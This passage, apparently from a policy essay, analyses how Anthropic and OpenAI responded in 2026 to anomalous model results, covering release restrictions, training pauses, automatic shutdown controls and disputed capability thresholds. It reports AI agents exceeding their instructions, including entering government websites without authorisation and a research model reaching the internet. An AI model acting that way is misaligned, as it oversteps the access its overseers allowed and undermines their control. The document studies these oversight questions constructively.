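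False alarms can also make staff less attentive. With a threshold of 2%, the company can be right to act even if as many as 49 alarms in 50 are false. Suppose each false alarm makes staff respond a little less carefully, so that f falls by 5%. After 49 of them, f is 8% of its original value and the threshold has risen from 2% to about 25%. The company can slow this decline by automating the responses that take the fewest resources, so that they don't depend on staff attention, and by having staff respond only to the few alarms that pass a check.

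### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview

Anthropic took several precautions with Mythos Preview while it couldn't yet fully explain the model's high scores. Because results during training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review of the model's alignment before making it widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. This was its first such review, intended to make sure the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems.

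Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to a limited number of partner organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though it held that the model had not crossed its capability threshold for automated research. These positions are consistent, since the model's hacking ability was dangerous whether it was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Anthropic therefore didn't need to wait for the next model before restricting this one. The restriction also had fairly small downsides, because the partners could use the model to repair software before attackers had anything similar.

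However, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, as the company pointed out in a footnote to the system card. The policy would have allowed a general release even though the company considered the model too dangerous for that. The public was therefore relying on the company's judgement, and the company could decide differently next time.

Restricting release also left internal use almost untouched. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but this wasn't a precaution, since it told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory models it didn't intend to release. The company had just raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development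 in general.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped more of its work than Anthropic did. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it suspended jobs in its research cluster in which frontier models might run code, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度 包括将对最新部署模型的强化学习训练暂停两周* (2026). In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest deployed model. Its largest reinforcement learning run remained on hold until safety checks were complete. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described this as a slowdown while the company overhauled its research and training systems.

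OpenAI was also worried about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its safety policy from April 2025, a model that reaches the "Critical" level in some capability needs safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, which is consistent with the action rule when the possible loss is large.

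The August measures did not solve the problem. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had also disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" once the company weighed this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

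| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or delayed | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Research jobs in which frontier models might run code | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest deployed model for two weeks, and the largest run for longer | The attack and Astra's possible hacking ability |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model's limited internet access |
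| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Persistence combined with unauthorised behaviour |

OpenAI first stopped a narrow set of jobs, then took broader steps as problems recurred. Its pauses lasted days or weeks, so it lost relatively little from them. It may have lost even less than it appeared to, because it was short of computing power and could have used the chips freed by a pause to serve customers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September.

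OpenAI's condition for ending the September pause was weak because outsiders had no way to check it. OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A pause gives a company time to investigate, but if the company hasn't said what the investigation must establish, commercial pressure can determine when the pause ends.

OpenAI began to address this before the pause was over, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Training would then stop unless someone could explain why it was safe, whereas in July it continued until something went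 badly wrong. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so for now a weaker document will be enough.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Training now runs without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

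Automatic stops fit the action rule well because they cause little disruption, can be reversed, and don't require anyone to understand the anomaly first. But the 35-second shutdown time is measured from when someone gives the order. OpenAI took four days, about 10,000 times as long, to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own models. A faster shutdown would have made little difference unless the company had also made that connection sooner.

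### What a written threshold asks a company to prove

The action rule uses probabilities, but most safety policies describe conditions that a model either meets or doesn't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate protections are ready. After an anomaly, the company usually can't tell whether such capabilities have appeared, so the policy's effect depends on whether development must stop until the company shows that they are absent or may continue until someone shows that they are present.

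Anthropic's threshold for research automation shows how much wording can matter. In April 2026, the company described the threshold as AI "compressing two years of progress into one". Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed it because the model's gains were "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D".

According to Cotra's summary, the policy that took effect in July has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup must be "plausibly attributable" to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

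The word "plausibly" shifts the burden of proof. Suppose progress has clearly doubled and Anthropic thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is the reason. That would not cross the threshold if the policy required the company to show that AI was responsible, but it does if AI only has to be a plausible cause. Anyone who disagrees then has to show that AI is an implausible explanation.

Nobody has put a number on "plausibly". If it means a 20% probability and proof means 95%, getting from one to the other takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 76. In the four-hypothesis example, the next model's result had a likelihood ratio of 10, so one more result of that strength would fall well short. A company that waited for proof could spend months collecting it while the acceleration continued.

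The word "expect" also makes the threshold easier to cross early. A lasting change of slope takes several releases to confirm, so a company that may act only on observed progress will always act late. The baseline makes the threshold harder to cross, because comparing recent progress with the company's fastest earlier rate would give a smaller acceleration than METR's comparison with the slow period before late 2025.

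The two conditions leave unclear exactly what has to double. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, as METR roughly estimated, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times its old rate. Those figures meet the conditions as Cotra summarises them, but would not meet a rule that AI must double the pace by itself. A shorter description from Anthropic's August risk report, quoted by SiliconANGLE, could be read either way: "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates".

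### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August, Anthropic's public position was still that it had not met the threshold. By early November, it had told potential investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted. Companies list many possible risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "may" means little here, but "imminently" is harder to dismiss as legal caution.

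In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR disagreed with the August conclusion and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

These two judgements are compatible. A threshold gives useful warning only if a company crosses it before the risk is high. The more burdensome the required response, the more reason a company has to conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold. If crossing it led only to easy preparations, Anthropic would have little reason to argue about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.

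Cotra went further the next day and concluded from METR's figures and the July policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was not speaking for it, and neither took part in the investigation nor saw the redacted evidence. Cotra was interpreting the rule and offered no new evidence about the pace.

| Who | When | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model |
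| Anthropic | August | Not crossed |
| Anthropic | By early November | May cross it imminently |
| METR | 5 November | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| Cotra | 6 November | Apparently crossed |

All these positions from August onwards are compatible with a pace close to double and a large measurement error. If the best estimate is 1.9 and its typical error is 0.4, there is a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more, which people could reasonably describe as either "not yet" or "plausibly". This uncertainty alone is not enough to support Cotra's position, but the July policy lets the company act on the progress it expects, and few people expected the pace to fall.

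On the invented figures used earlier, 40% is enough for Anthropic to use monitoring and restrictions, but not to add a long pause. A larger L or a shorter pause would change the answer. A yes-or-no threshold hides the need for these smaller steps, because a reader who hears "not crossed" will assume that nothing more needs to happen.

### Set the trigger before the data arrive

Both companies changed their rules while the anomalies were appearing. Anthropic's new wording took effect three months after Mythos Preview. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after it found that Astra might have reached a critical level. The changes may well be improvements, since experience exposes weaknesses nobody had thought of, but outsiders can't tell whether a company has improved a rule or fitted it to a result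 it already knew. Companies could help outsiders judge by publishing the verdict under both the old and new rules for the first year.

The trigger can be simple. A company could publish a forecast of its next model's score before training ends and commit to certain steps if the result exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin. With six releases a year and a scatter of 2 points, chance alone would set off a 5-point trigger in about 4% of years and a 6-point trigger in about 0.8%. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend line, so it would have set off only the 5-point trigger. Either trigger would have been defensible before April 2026, but anyone choosing between them now already knows that result.

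Someone also has to explain the anomaly by a fixed date. METR's list of common elements includes timetables for how often companies run their tests, but these don't set a deadline for explaining a strange result. In July, OpenAI resumed testing before the people in charge had understood its agents' messages. A named person responsible for explaining those messages, with the authority to keep the tests stopped, might have found the problem before the attack.

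This person should not be on the team that built the model or among the managers who want to release it. The engineers who warned against launching Challenger worked for the managers who overruled them.

A company needs separate deadlines for the two main questions, because they take different amounts of time to answer. An outside group can usually find out within weeks whether a score is an artefact. Finding out whether a real anomaly will last requires waiting for later models, which may take six months to arrive.

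| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A score more than 5 points above the published forecast |
| Same day | Extra monitoring and restricted internal access |
| Within two weeks | The named person reports the results of an independent retest |
| Within six months | The same person reports whether later models fit the old trend or a new one |
| If a deadline passes without an explanation | The company treats the anomaly as real and keeps the restrictions |
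| To end the restrictions | A written explanation that outside reviewers have examined |

The numbers are illustrative. The fifth row matters more than the numbers because, without it, a company that fails to investigate gets the same result as one that investigates and finds nothing wrong.

### Let outsiders see the evidence

A company's own explanation is hard to trust when the company's permission to continue depends on it. METR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in the research-automation section of its February report. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found in October. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and it would probably have disagreed based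 on Anthropic's evidence alone.

How much reviewers can contribute depends on their access. METR published two reviews of different parts of the August report, on very different terms.

| | Misalignment section | Research-automation section |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 20 October | 5 November |
| Main evidence | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The private report and extensive internal data |
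| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information |
| Result | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking their work. Even so, a reader who sees only published reviews can't know how many others a company has blocked. The November terms were better because METR could always disclose that Anthropic had removed something.

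Anthropic used that right extensively in METR's main investigation of the company's pace of progress. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster.

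That objection is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the details could still be shown to more people in confidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

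Companies could share the probability they assign to having crossed a threshold without revealing research secrets. Anthropic's public statement in August, "not yet by a factor of 2", fairly summarized its central estimate but left out its view that a higher figure was plausible. If Anthropic had published a probability, such as 40%, governments and competitors could have compared it with their own estimates of the costs and losses and decided which precautions to take, without waiting for Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed.
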